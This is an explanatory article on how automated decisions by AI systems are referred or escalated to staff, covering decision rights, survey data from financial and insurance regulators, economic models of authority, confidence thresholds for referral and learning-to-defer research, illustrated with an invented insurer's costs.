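# Escalation paths and decision rights for AI: when automated decisions are referred to senior staff

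## How an automated decision reaches a person

Banks, insurers, hospitals and software companies use AI systems to make decisions about loans, claims, patients and code changes. An automated decision is one that an AI system makes, or settles in practice even though a member of staff formally signs it. An organisation that wants people to handle some of these cases needs an escalation path, which is a fixed sequence of people or roles to whom a decision can pass. The path depends on decision rights, which are the recognised authority to make, approve or overturn a given kind of decision.

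An AI system refers a case by passing it to a person. A system or a person escalates a decision by passing it to someone with more authority. For example, a claims system might refer a doubtful claim to a claims handler, who might then escalate it to the claims manager.

Companies referred decisions to senior staff long before they had AI. Under management by exception, subordinates handle routine matters and report only what departs from the plan. The engineer Frederick Taylor recommended this to factory managers in 1903. Under spending limits based on rank, a clerk might approve up to $5,000, a manager up to $50,000, and a director anything larger. Some companies also require two people to sign before money leaves an account, so one person's mistake or dishonesty is not enough to cause a loss.

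Before an AI system's decision can be referred to a person, somebody has to notice that the case is an exception. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the Australian Gradient Institute, describes an ordinary company in which managers write the rules and front-line staff use their discretion where the rules are unclear or don't cover a case. A clerk can stop and ask about an odd case, but a scoring model returns a number for it as it would for any other. If such a system replaces the front-line staff but has a working escalation path, people can still use discretion in the cases that the organisation's rules pick out for referral, though not in the rest. The guide's conclusion that all discretion towards customers disappears therefore goes too far for a system of this kind.

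### The path of one claim

This example uses an imaginary insurer and invented figures. The insurer's AI system decides 10,000 claims a day. It is right on 98% of the 8,000 easy claims, 88% of the 1,500 harder ones and 68% of the 500 hardest. It therefore makes 160, 180 and 160 errors respectively, or 500 a day in total. A staff review costs $20, and an uncorrected error costs $200.

One of the 500 hardest claims comes from a customer who wants $3,200 for water damage in a kitchen. The system decides first. Caetano and colleagues explain how such systems usually work, using the example of a bank loan. A learning algorithm uses records of whether past customers repaid to produce a model that estimates the probability that a new applicant will repay. The system then turns this probability into a yes or a no. The insurer's system does much the same with past claims. It decides to pay the kitchen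 claim, with 68% confidence that this is right.

A trigger is the condition that causes a referral. The insurer refers every decision with a confidence below a threshold of 90%, so it refers this one, at 68%. At 95%, the system would have paid at once and no one would have looked at the file. An insurer can also refer claims above a certain amount, or claims on which two models disagree, and for some decisions the law requires a person.

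The software then routes the claim to a queue for staff who know household policies, where it waits until a reviewer opens it. The reviewer, the person who receives a referred decision, can confirm it, override it (replace it with another), or pass it on. Here the file contains a plumber's report of a slow leak, which the policy excludes, so the reviewer overrides the system and refuses the claim. A reviewer unsure what the policy wording meant could have escalated the claim to a senior handler. Neither could switch the system off because of this one claim. That requires stop authority, the right to suspend a whole system, which is separate from the right to change one of its decisions.

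Finally, the insurer records what the system decided, how confident it was, what the reviewer did and why. It can use these records to calculate the referral rate, which is the share of all decisions that go to a person, here 2,000 out of 10,000, or 20%. It can also calculate the override rate, which is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change. If they correct all 340 errors among the 2,000 referred claims and change nothing else, the override rate is 17%. If reviewers almost never change decisions in which the system's confidence was between 85% and 90%, the insurer might lower the threshold to 85% to avoid those reviews. However, the records cover only referred claims, so they contain no information about errors among the 8,000 claims that the system settled alone.

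### Approval, exceptions and later checks

The kitchen claim reached a person because the insurer refers exceptions. The insurer could instead have people approve every decision before it takes effect, or let all decisions take effect and check some afterwards. The table gives the daily cost of each arrangement for this invented insurer. It assumes that reviewers catch every error they see, and that the insurer can undo at no cost any error it finds later.

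| Arrangement | Reviews | Cost of reviews | Errors left | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | $0 | 500 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Approval before every action | 10,000 | $200,000 | 0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Referral of the 2,000 less certain claims | 2,000 | $40,000 | 160 | $32,000 | $72,000 |
| Later check of 500 claims at random | 500 | $10,000 | 475 | $95,000 | $105,000 |

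Requiring approval before every action costs twice as much as the errors it prevents, and makes every customer wait for a person. It makes more sense where actions are few and one mistake is very expensive or impossible to reverse. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools, often use a version of it, pausing to request approval before they act. A tired reviewer can still approve an error, and because nineteen of every twenty claims are correct, a reviewer who confirms everything will seem right nearly all the time.

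A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve or check a system's decisions. Some regulators doubt how much having one achieves. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought retaining overall accountability was more important.

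Referral of exceptions is the cheapest arrangement in the table, but it misses errors on claims that don't trigger a referral. The system decides 160 of the 8,000 easy claims wrongly, and none of them reaches a reviewer. The insurer could catch them by referring every claim, but it would spend $160,000 on extra reviews to save $32,000. The right threshold depends on the cost of a review and the expected cost of an error, and a simple formula can be used to calculate it.

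Checking a random sample of 500 claims afterwards costs $10,000 and finds about 25 errors, worth $5,000. But about eight of those errors will be among the 400 or so claims from the easy group, which the referral rule never selects. The sample also gives the insurer an estimate of the overall error rate, 5%, that is usually within two percentage points of the truth. If the rate doubled after a software update, the insurer would probably see it within a day. However, a sample this small can easily miss a rare kind of error, even a serious one. Some decisions also can't be corrected afterwards, because the money has gone or the patient has already missed the treatment.

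An organisation can combine the arrangements. If the insurer refers the 2,000 uncertain claims and also checks 400 of the other 8,000 at random, the checks cost $8,000 a day and recover about $1,600. The insurer therefore pays about $6,400 a day to find out how often the system's confident decisions are wrong.

### Calibration and automation bias

The $72,000 in the table depends on the system's confidence scores being honest and on the reviewers paying attention.

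Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In a well calibrated system, 90% of the decisions with a stated confidence of 90% are right. Suppose instead that the insurer's system is as accurate as before but gives a confidence of 95% to the 500 hardest claims, of which it gets only 68% right. Those claims no longer trigger a review. The insurer saves $10,000 on reviews but lets another 160 errors through, so its daily cost rises from $72,000 to $94,000.

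Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a system recommends paying a claim for a stolen laptop, but the file contains a receipt dated a week after the theft. The reviewer sees the receipt, assumes the system has taken it into account, and confirms the payment. If reviewers let half of the 340 errors in the referred claims pass this way, 330 errors remain each day. Those errors and the reviews together cost $106,000, which is more than the insurer would lose without reviewers.

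### How much firms leave to the system

The most recent official figures on AI in finance come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. It is the Bank's fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, another financial regulator. According to DIGIT's news report on the results, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied and 86% of them use AI. Only 105 firms completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on AI agents. Of those firms, 80% have deployed agents and another 14% plan to within a year.

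The answers on autonomy overlap because one firm can have several kinds of agent. Agents support human decisions at 80% of the firms. At 46%, they carry out actions within predefined rules, and at 22% they need human approval for certain actions. At 2%, agents have broad autonomy and can start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. For escalation, the 46% probably matters more than the 2%, because an agent that acts within fixed rules may not need approval for each action, so a person sees a case only if the rules require it to be referred.

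Firms are much more careful about using AI agents where money or customers are involved. In DIGIT's figures, no more than 9% use agents, or plan to in the coming year, to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

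The last stage of the path, where a firm learns from its records, looks weaker. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full survey have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half report ongoing monitoring and around half report periodic reviews of their systems.

Firms reported all of this about themselves in a voluntary survey, as Whittaker (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. The percentages are also shares of firms, and a bank counts once whether its agents settle ten cases a day or a million, so a referral rate can't be calculated from these figures.

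The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), counted uses of AI rather than firms. The 118 firms that replied reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, or about 13% of all uses. The Bank's definition of semi-autonomous is close to referral of exceptions, because the system makes a range of decisions alone but is designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2% of uses. This is not comparable with the 2% figure from 2026, which is a share of firms.

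US insurance regulators have asked about claims more directly, through National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) surveys of car, home, life and health insurers. The NAIC distinguishes supportive, augmented and automated systems. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026) reviewed the surveys in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* and found that in claims and fraud work, AI more often supports or augments human decisions than replaces them. However, the car insurance survey dates from 2021 and the home and life surveys from 2023, so these findings may be out of date.

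*2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) summarises the answers of 93 health insurers, 76 of which sell individual medical plans. For those plans, 38 companies reported AI that detects possible fraud and refers the claim, and 29 reported AI that automatically decides claims it does not consider fraudulent. Some companies also use AI to route claims to manual examiners. In prior authorisation, where the insurer must agree to a treatment before the patient has it, 52 companies reported AI for approvals and 9 for denials. These counts can include systems that are still planned or in early trials, but the gap suggests that insurers are far more willing to let a system approve a treatment than refuse one.

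## Dividing decision rights between systems, staff and managers

Every organisation that uses AI for decisions has to settle who makes each kind of decision, who can change it, and who can refer a case to someone else. An insurer, for example, might let an AI system approve treatments but leave refusals to people. Organisations divide these decision rights in advance, either in a written policy or just through software permissions. A person who formally holds one of these rights may still have little control over what happens.

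### Formal and real authority

Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, the actual control over it. Aghion and Tirole introduced the distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), where they observed that top executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

In their model, a manager and a subordinate look for a project, and at first neither knows what any project is worth. By making an effort, the manager has a probability E of finding out, and the subordinate has a probability e. An informed manager picks the project that is best for her, worth B. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes the one he likes best, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his interests match hers. She approves his proposal, because without information she would probably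 choose something worse. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect to gain

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose B is $100, E is 10%, e is 90% and α is 0.8. The manager expects $10 from projects she chooses herself and about $65 from proposals she approves without being able to judge them. She always has the right to decide, but she chooses the project herself only 10% of the time.

In the model, becoming informed is worth (1 − eα)B to the manager, or $28 in this example. If the subordinate improves until e and α are both 95%, it is worth only about $10, so a sensible manager checks less as the subordinate gets better.

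A manager who signs off AI output is in much the same position. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example asks one manager to approve 400 of the system's decisions in an eight-hour day. If reading a file properly takes 12 minutes, she can read 40 files. She has only formal authority over the other 360, which are automated decisions even though she signs them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, managers are more likely to approve proposals without examining them when they are overloaded or must decide quickly.

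Approving proposals without reading them makes sense only if they are better on average than doing nothing. If some of them would cause serious losses, a manager who can't judge a proposal can still require evidence that it isn't one of them. The insurer's manager might approve a payment only if the file shows that the policy was in force on the day of the damage, which takes a few seconds to check.

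A manager can also let subordinates act and step in afterwards, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. Reversing their decision costs money, so she does it only when the mistake costs more than the reversal. If the insurer spends $150 to recover a payment, a manager who finds a $100 overpayment will not try to recover it. Later checks are therefore worth less than they seemed in the table of the insurer's costs, which assumed free reversals.

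The rate at which managers overrule proposals is an unreliable measure of real authority because, as Aghion and Tirole warn, subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. The problem is simpler with AI, since the override rate would be close to zero whether the system were excellent or the manager never reviewed its proposals.

### Passing harder cases up

Managers can keep real authority over the hardest decisions if they don't have to look at the easy ones. In a model of such an organisation published by the economist Luis Garicano in 2000, workers solve routine problems and pass harder ones up. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses a simple version of this model.

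A worker with knowledge z can solve a share z of all problems, and asks a more knowledgeable senior about the rest. Each question takes up h of the senior's time, where 1 is the time a worker spends on a routine case. The senior spends this time even if she turns out not to know the answer. The number of workers, n, that one senior can support is given by

h × n × (1 − z) = 1.

If workers pass up 10% of cases, and each of these takes a senior half as long as a routine case takes a worker, one senior can support 20 workers, because 0.5 × 20 × 0.1 = 1. While the 20 workers handle one case each, two cases reach the senior and fill her time. If workers passed up 20% of cases, she could support only 10 of them, and at 5% she could support 40.

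The arrangement solves more problems because the senior spends no time on cases that others can solve. Suppose that a team has 20 workers, who can each solve 90% of problems, and one senior, who can solve 98%. If all 21 worked separately, they would solve about 19.0 of every 21 problems they tried. If the senior only answered questions, the workers would solve 19.6 of every 20 they tried.

The model assumes that workers who can't solve a problem know that they can't. An AI system that pays the wrong claim with 95% confidence breaks this assumption, because nobody refers the unsolved problem to a senior. The model also assumes that the senior can solve everything the worker can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops that assumption for people and AI. In its model, people and machines can each solve some problems that the other can't, and together they can solve some that neither can alone. If that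 is right, sending a case from a system to a person can replace a correct decision with a wrong one, however senior the person is.

### What changes when AI joins the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents, all with the same level of knowledge, to the hierarchy. They assume computing power is plentiful, so only people's time limits what people and AI can do together.

If the AI knows about as much as an ordinary worker, it takes over routine cases, and the most knowledgeable seniors spend their time on the problems it can't solve. Some of the better workers become seniors too. The people who still do routine work then have to ask less knowledgeable colleagues for help, and solve fewer of their cases. An organisation could easily overlook this problem. The insurer might assign its best claims handlers to the system's referrals and leave its junior staff with nobody knowledgeable to ask.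 Ide and Talamàs cite anecdotal evidence from research on investment banks, where junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI has taken over some of their tasks.

If the AI knows as much as the senior staff did, the least knowledgeable staff take their hard cases to it, and some former seniors go back to routine work.

The formula for the number of workers one senior can support still applies when the workers are AI agents. Ide and Talamàs give examples in which AI can solve 42.5% or 85% of problems and each question takes half as long as a routine case. One senior can support the equivalent of only three or four workers at 42.5%, and about 13 at 85%.

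Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only give advice, perhaps because regulators forbid it to act alone. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI, because some computing power goes unused. But the least knowledgeable people earn more, since the AI helps them without competing for their work. The most knowledgeable earn more when the AI can act alone, because it then does routine work for them.

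These results come from a theory of wages and jobs across a whole economy. In its main model, a problem can go up only one level, and authority depends only on knowledge. Real organisations also give decision rights to people because they are legally responsible or because customers expect to deal with a person.

Giving staff the final word may also keep them interested in the cases. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains from his own research only when his superior doesn't overrule him. If she is informed half the time, his effort is worth half as much to him as if she were never informed. If she is informed 90% of the time, it is worth a tenth as much. He has more reason to make the effort if he has the final word, because she can't overrule him. A claims handler who knew that an AI system would usually have the final word would similarly have less reason to look into a case.

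Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model this problem. An organisation can give the final decision to an AI system or to a person. The AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but a person who has the final decision has more reason to learn about the options. An organisation that needs the person's effort is more likely to let them decide. It may even spend less on making the AI reliable, or adopt an AI that may be biased. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), where Athey is a professor, compared the danger of relying on AI to falling asleep at the wheel.

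One practical reading of the model is that an insurer should leave some whole decisions to its handlers, even ones the system would make slightly better, if it wants them to be able to judge the hard claims. This makes more sense than deliberately buying a worse system. But the model doesn't establish how large this effect is, and an insurer could also keep handlers attentive by testing them or paying them for accuracy.

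### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

Few managers could put numbers into these models. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from the MIT research centre CISR, offers a rougher method. It draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, finance, manufacturing and law. It sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determines the answer) and risk (how bad a mistake would be). Its examples come from One New Zealand, a telecoms company that was running more than fifty AI agents in early 2026.

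| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Division of work | Example at One New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts, and a person watches for patterns | Grouping customers for marketing |
| Consequential | Low | High | AI acts within set limits, and people handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | AI produces options, and people judge them | Ideas for marketing campaigns |
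| Strategic | High | High | Executives decide, and AI supplies analysis | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

For the consequential type, MIT CISR doesn't recommend sending every high-risk decision to a person. If the right answer is clear, a company can set limits in advance and have people deal with the exceptions. One New Zealand's AI agents resolve more than 60% of customers' questions in its app. The company decided that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. But its leaders also ruled that it must never get a customer's price wrong, and the company uses this rule to decide which customer interactions need a person. It also tries new agents on small groups of customers first.

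A decision can change type as a company gives its agents more to do. One New Zealand's marketing teams first had agents write content, which people could correct before it did any harm. They are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish and adapt to customers' behaviour. MIT CISR treats this as a move from exploratory to strategic decisions, which should involve executives.

One New Zealand also requires every agent to have a named business owner before it goes into use. The owner is accountable for the agent's results, monitors it, tests its accuracy and improves it over time. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial records, but a finance leader who worked in the AI and data team developed it and looked after it from day to day. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the chief financial officer had formal authority, and the finance leader probably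 had much of the real authority. Naming a senior owner makes clear who must answer for a mistake, but the owner still needs time to look for mistakes, and the company still has to decide whether the owner also has stop authority.

The briefing describes practice, mostly as executives see it in their own companies. The researchers did not test whether the matrix improves decisions, for example by comparing companies that divide decision rights this way with companies that don't. They also don't report how often One New Zealand's agents have got a price wrong.

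An AI system's authority can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers customers' billing questions. At first the agent drafts replies, and an employee edits and sends them. Then the company adds a send button next to each draft, and the easiest thing to do is send the draft unread. The agent now has much more real authority, although nobody has changed the employee's job description.

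Holmström argues that being able to do a task doesn't give a system the authority to do it, and proposes a "delegation contract", an internal record of what an agent may do in a particular process, what evidence it needs, when it must stop and refer the case, and how the company can withdraw its authority. A billing agent, for example, might send a standard reply about an invoice if all the records match, but never waive a fee. The manager of the process owns the record, and technical, legal and risk staff check it. A senior business owner must approve the agent's level of autonomy before it can change records or write to customers. (Canada's federal government similarly requires approval from a higher rank for systems with a greater impact.) The company reviews the contract after any major change, such as a new model or an unexplained shift in the override rate. The proposal seems sensible,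 but Holmström doesn't test it.

### The right to start a referral

The right to decide a case is separate from the right to send it to someone else. A call-centre clerk might have no power to change a decision on a claim but still be able to move the claim from the system to a handler. A system might have the power to settle claims but no way to refer them, so it has to decide even when its confidence is very low. Organisations can also let staff work through the cases and choose which ones to hand to the system.

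Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, compared having an AI pass cases to people with having people pass cases to an AI. Their working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), gives the details. They recruited 449 people online and asked each to classify 100 photographs by choosing from ten labels. Some worked alone, while others could press a button to hand a photograph to an image-recognition model. These participants knew the model's overall accuracy but did not see its answers, and they earned the same for a correct answer whether they or the model gave it.

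In the reverse arrangement, the AI kept a photograph if its confidence in its best answer was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Otherwise, it passed the photograph to a person.

| Arrangement | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could hand photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that passed photographs to people | 87.0% |

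People gained little from being able to hand work over, and the difference was not statistically significant. They would have done better to give the AI everything. The AI gained ten percentage points by passing photographs to people, even though they were less accurate on average, because people and the AI made different mistakes. Even a perfect division of the work, which would get a photograph right whenever either the person or the AI did, would have reached only 89.9% accuracy. Only three of the 146 pairs of one person and the AI did worse than the AI alone.

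People had trouble choosing which photographs to hand over. They handed photographs over more often as difficulty rose, but only among the easier ones. Among photographs that fewer than 70% of people could classify, difficulty did not affect how often they handed them over.

In a second experiment, with 453 people, Fügener and colleagues asked participants to rate their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. They advised one group to hand the AI every photograph rated below 4, and applied this rule automatically for another group. Accuracy under the automatic rule was 2.7 percentage points higher than when people chose freely, but only roughly equal to that of the AI working alone. Participants who received the advice largely followed it, so reluctance to use AI doesn't explain the result. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people are poor judges of what they know. They also cite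 earlier research in which training barely improved this ability, so experienced staff may have the same problem.

The AI did well partly because its confidence was well calibrated on average. Its average confidence was 76.9%, and it classified 77 of the 100 photographs correctly.

But a company probably shouldn't expect a gain as large as ten points. The researchers worked out the AI's referrals after the experiment, using answers from people who had classified all 100 photographs without seeing what the AI had chosen. A claims reviewer usually sees the system's decision first and may just accept it. The participants also had no customers waiting.

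Staff who choose what to hand over also consider whether they think the system will be right. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants were much more likely to delegate a decision to an AI if they believed the AI would get it right. Their knowledge of AI did not reliably affect how often they delegated. General training about AI may therefore improve these choices less than showing staff how often the system is right about each kind of case.

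Few other experiments have tested who should pass cases to whom. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a 2024 review of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a small subset of which involved structured delegation of decisions. The available evidence favours letting a well calibrated system start most referrals. Staff also need the right to start them, because they sometimes learn things the system has no record of. If the insurer's system were 95% confident about paying for the water damage in the kitchen, it would not refer the claim, but a clerk who heard from the customer that the pipe had been dripping since the spring could still send it to a handler.

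## Setting a confidence threshold for referral

A system that starts its own referrals needs a rule for choosing which cases to refer. The simplest rule is a confidence threshold, which an organisation can calculate from the cost of a review and the cost of an error.

Let c_r be the cost of a review, c_e the cost of an uncorrected error, and p the probability that the system's decision is right. A decision that the system makes alone has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_e. If reviewers are always right, a referred decision costs c_r. Referral is therefore cheaper when c_r is less than (1 − p)c_e, or

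p < 1 − c_r/c_e.

For the insurer, whose reviews cost $20 and errors cost $200, this gives a threshold of 1 − 20/200, or 90%, which the insurer already uses. A claim with exactly 90% confidence has a 10% chance of a $200 error, so the expected loss is $20, the same as the cost of a review.

At that threshold, the insurer refers 2,000 claims a day, which cuts its daily cost from $100,000 to $72,000. Referring only the 500 hardest claims, which the system gets right 68% of the time, would cut it to $78,000, so most of the saving comes from those 500 reviews. A review avoids an average of $64 in errors on each of the hardest claims, $24 on each of the other 1,500 referred claims, and $4 on an easy claim.

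The idea comes from pattern recognition, where a machine that classifies images or characters can decline to classify a doubtful one. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for declining and worked out how the error rate depends on the rejection rate. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates, the rule only requires the system to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the threshold is 80%, and a confidence of 88% leads to the same decision as 96%. Even this can be hard, because people rarely have the complete knowledge of the probabilities that Chow assumed, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out.

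### Reviewers who make mistakes

Now suppose that reviewers are right with probability q. A referral then costs c_r + (1 − q)c_e, because the insurer pays for the review and sometimes suffers an error anyway. This is less than (1 − p)c_e when

p < q − c_r/c_e.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for an AI agent that must either answer or pass the task to a stronger, more expensive model. The insurer's threshold falls from 90% to 85% if its reviewers are right 95% of the time.

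| Claims referred each day | Total cost if reviewers are always right | Total cost if reviewers are right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The 500 hardest | $78,000 | $83,000 |
| The 2,000 less certain | $72,000 | $92,000 |
| All 10,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |

A fallible reviewer should receive fewer cases because each review prevents fewer errors. On the 1,500 harder claims, a review raises accuracy from 88% to 95%, which is worth $14, but the review costs $20. On the hardest claims, it raises accuracy from 68% to 95%, which is worth $54. On the easy claims, where the system is right 98% of the time, reviewers would increase the number of errors from 160 to 400.

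If reviewers are missing errors, the insurer would do better to improve the reviews before referring more claims as a precaution. The 1,500 harder claims are worth referring only if reviewers are right more than 98% of the time, and even the hardest claims are worth referring only if reviewers are right more than 78% of the time.

In the photograph experiment by Fügener and colleagues, the AI referred a photograph when its confidence was below people's average accuracy, which is this rule with no charge for a review.

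The 95% figure is invented, and real reviewers may be much less accurate. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested referral on 15 datasets from areas such as credit, fraud and health. They found that referral saved money only when reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time, though this limit depends on the costs assumed in the study.

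The formula also uses the same reviewer accuracy for every claim, but claims that are hard for a system are often hard for people too. If reviewers were right on only 75% of the hardest claims, a $20 review would be worth only $14. Shaikh gives a similar warning about a simulation in which a weaker and a stronger model together beat the stronger one alone. In the simulation, the stronger model did equally well on easy and hard tasks, and without that assumption the advantage could vanish. The cost of a review can also vary. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) calculate a threshold that changes with the number of cases already waiting.

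### Learning to defer

An organisation can estimate, for each case, whether the person or the system is more likely to be right, instead of using one average for all reviews. Researchers call this learning to defer. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic rule, which is to refer a case when the person's chance of being right is higher than the system's confidence in its best answer. This assumes reviews are free. If they aren't, the person's chance of being right has to exceed the system's confidence by more than c_r/c_e, which is ten percentage points for the insurer.

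Suppose the insurer's system is 80% confident about two claims. One is for a burst pipe, and reviewers get such claims right 97% of the time. The other depends on photographs of a damaged car, and reviewers get such claims right 70% of the time. With a threshold of 85%, the system would refer both. With learning to defer, it would refer the burst pipe claim and decide the car claim itself. It might also refer a claim above the threshold. If the system were 88% confident and reviewers were right about such claims 99% of the time, a review would be worth $22, slightly more than it costs.

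Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the standard way to train such a system, which Mozannar and Sontag introduced in 2020. The organisation collects past cases for which it knows both the right answer and the person's answer. The model gives a score to each possible answer and another score to deferral, and the scores add up to 1. For each past case, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

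−log(s_right) − m × log(s_defer).

Here s_right is the score of the right answer and s_defer is the score of deferral. The number m is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise, so the model gains from deferring only on cases the person got right. With enough data, each answer's score becomes proportional to the probability that the answer is right, and the deferral score becomes proportional to the probability that the person is right. The system refers the case if deferral scores highest, and otherwise gives the answer with the highest score.

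The insurer would have trouble collecting the data. It sees reviewers' decisions only on the claims it refers, so it would also have to send them a sample of the claims it would otherwise decide automatically, and find out the right answer by some other means.

A reviewer may also have information that the system lacks. Suppose the system is 80% confident about a group of similar claims. Reviewers get 99% right when the customer has phoned with extra details, and 75% right otherwise. If a fifth of the customers have phoned, the reviewers' average is just under 80%. A system with no record of the calls would keep every claim, including the fifth on which reviewers would do far better. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a system can't in general find the best division of work when people use information it can't observe. They also point out that, with this method, the system needs more detailed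 information about when an expert is right as the expert gets better. This is awkward because a system that could completely predict the expert's answers might not need the expert.

Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. Their own method gives the system a record of whether the person was right on recent referrals, so it can send fewer cases to a tired reviewer. In tests on image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was more accurate than standard learning to defer, but the reviewers were all simulated.

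### Errors in the confidence score

Both methods depend on the system's estimate of its own accuracy. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that a constant bias in this estimate raises costs, and that a larger bias raises them more. If the stated confidence is always five points too high, the system acts as if its threshold were five points lower.

For the insurer with perfect reviewers, a score five points too high would show the 88% claims as 93%. The system would stop referring them, and the daily cost would rise from $72,000 to $78,000. If the score were nine points too low, the easy claims would show 89% confidence instead of 98%, and the system would refer all 10,000 claims at a cost of $200,000.

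Good calibration isn't enough either. The insurer's system is right on 95% of all claims, so if it gave every claim a confidence of 95%, it would be perfectly calibrated but would never refer anything. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The system that always states 95% would score 0.0475, while one that correctly states 98%, 88% or 68% would score about 0.0424, a small difference that is worth $28,000 a day to the insurer.

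The most damaging cases are those the system gets wrong with high confidence. In one of Shaikh's simulations, a weaker model could pass tasks to a stronger one. Shaikh then made 30% of the tasks that the weaker model would fail look like tasks it would get right. Overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Although the weaker model needed more help, the share of tasks it passed to the stronger one fell from 47% to 37%.

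A similar problem can affect rare cases even when the average looks good. Singh and colleagues tested conformal prediction, a method in which the system lists every answer it can't rule out and refers the case unless exactly one is left. They set the system to include the right answer in its list in 90% of cases overall, but for rare and costly cases, such as frauds and equipment failures, it did so only 30.5% of the time on average. Setting the 90% target separately for rare and common cases raised this to 92.2%. However, the system then referred 38.3% of all cases instead of 12.5%, about three times as many.

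### Whether language models refer the right cases

A company can also let a language model decide when to refer a case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models, two from each of four families. In the four main tasks, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve an application, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth task used moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, and the six models tested on it referred at least two thirds of the dilemmas.

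Each model made a prediction, then saw that prediction and chose whether to act on it or refer the case. The researchers usually supplied an accuracy figure. For example, they said a simple statistical model had found that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. At first they said nothing about costs. They compared how often each model referred cases at different levels of accuracy and estimated the level at which it would refer half of them, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

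The last column of the table is an illustration, not a result of the study. It applies each threshold to the insurer's claims as a strict cut-off, and assumes that the confidence scores are accurate and that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Daily cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $100,000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $100,000 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $78,000 |
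| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $78,000 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $72,000 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $72,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | $200,000 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | $200,000 |

A threshold over 100% means that the model would refer more than half of its cases even if it were always right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models had no information about costs. But a company that installs one of these models without testing it gets a threshold that nobody there chose. The model's size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 points higher than the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini's was 38 points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano.

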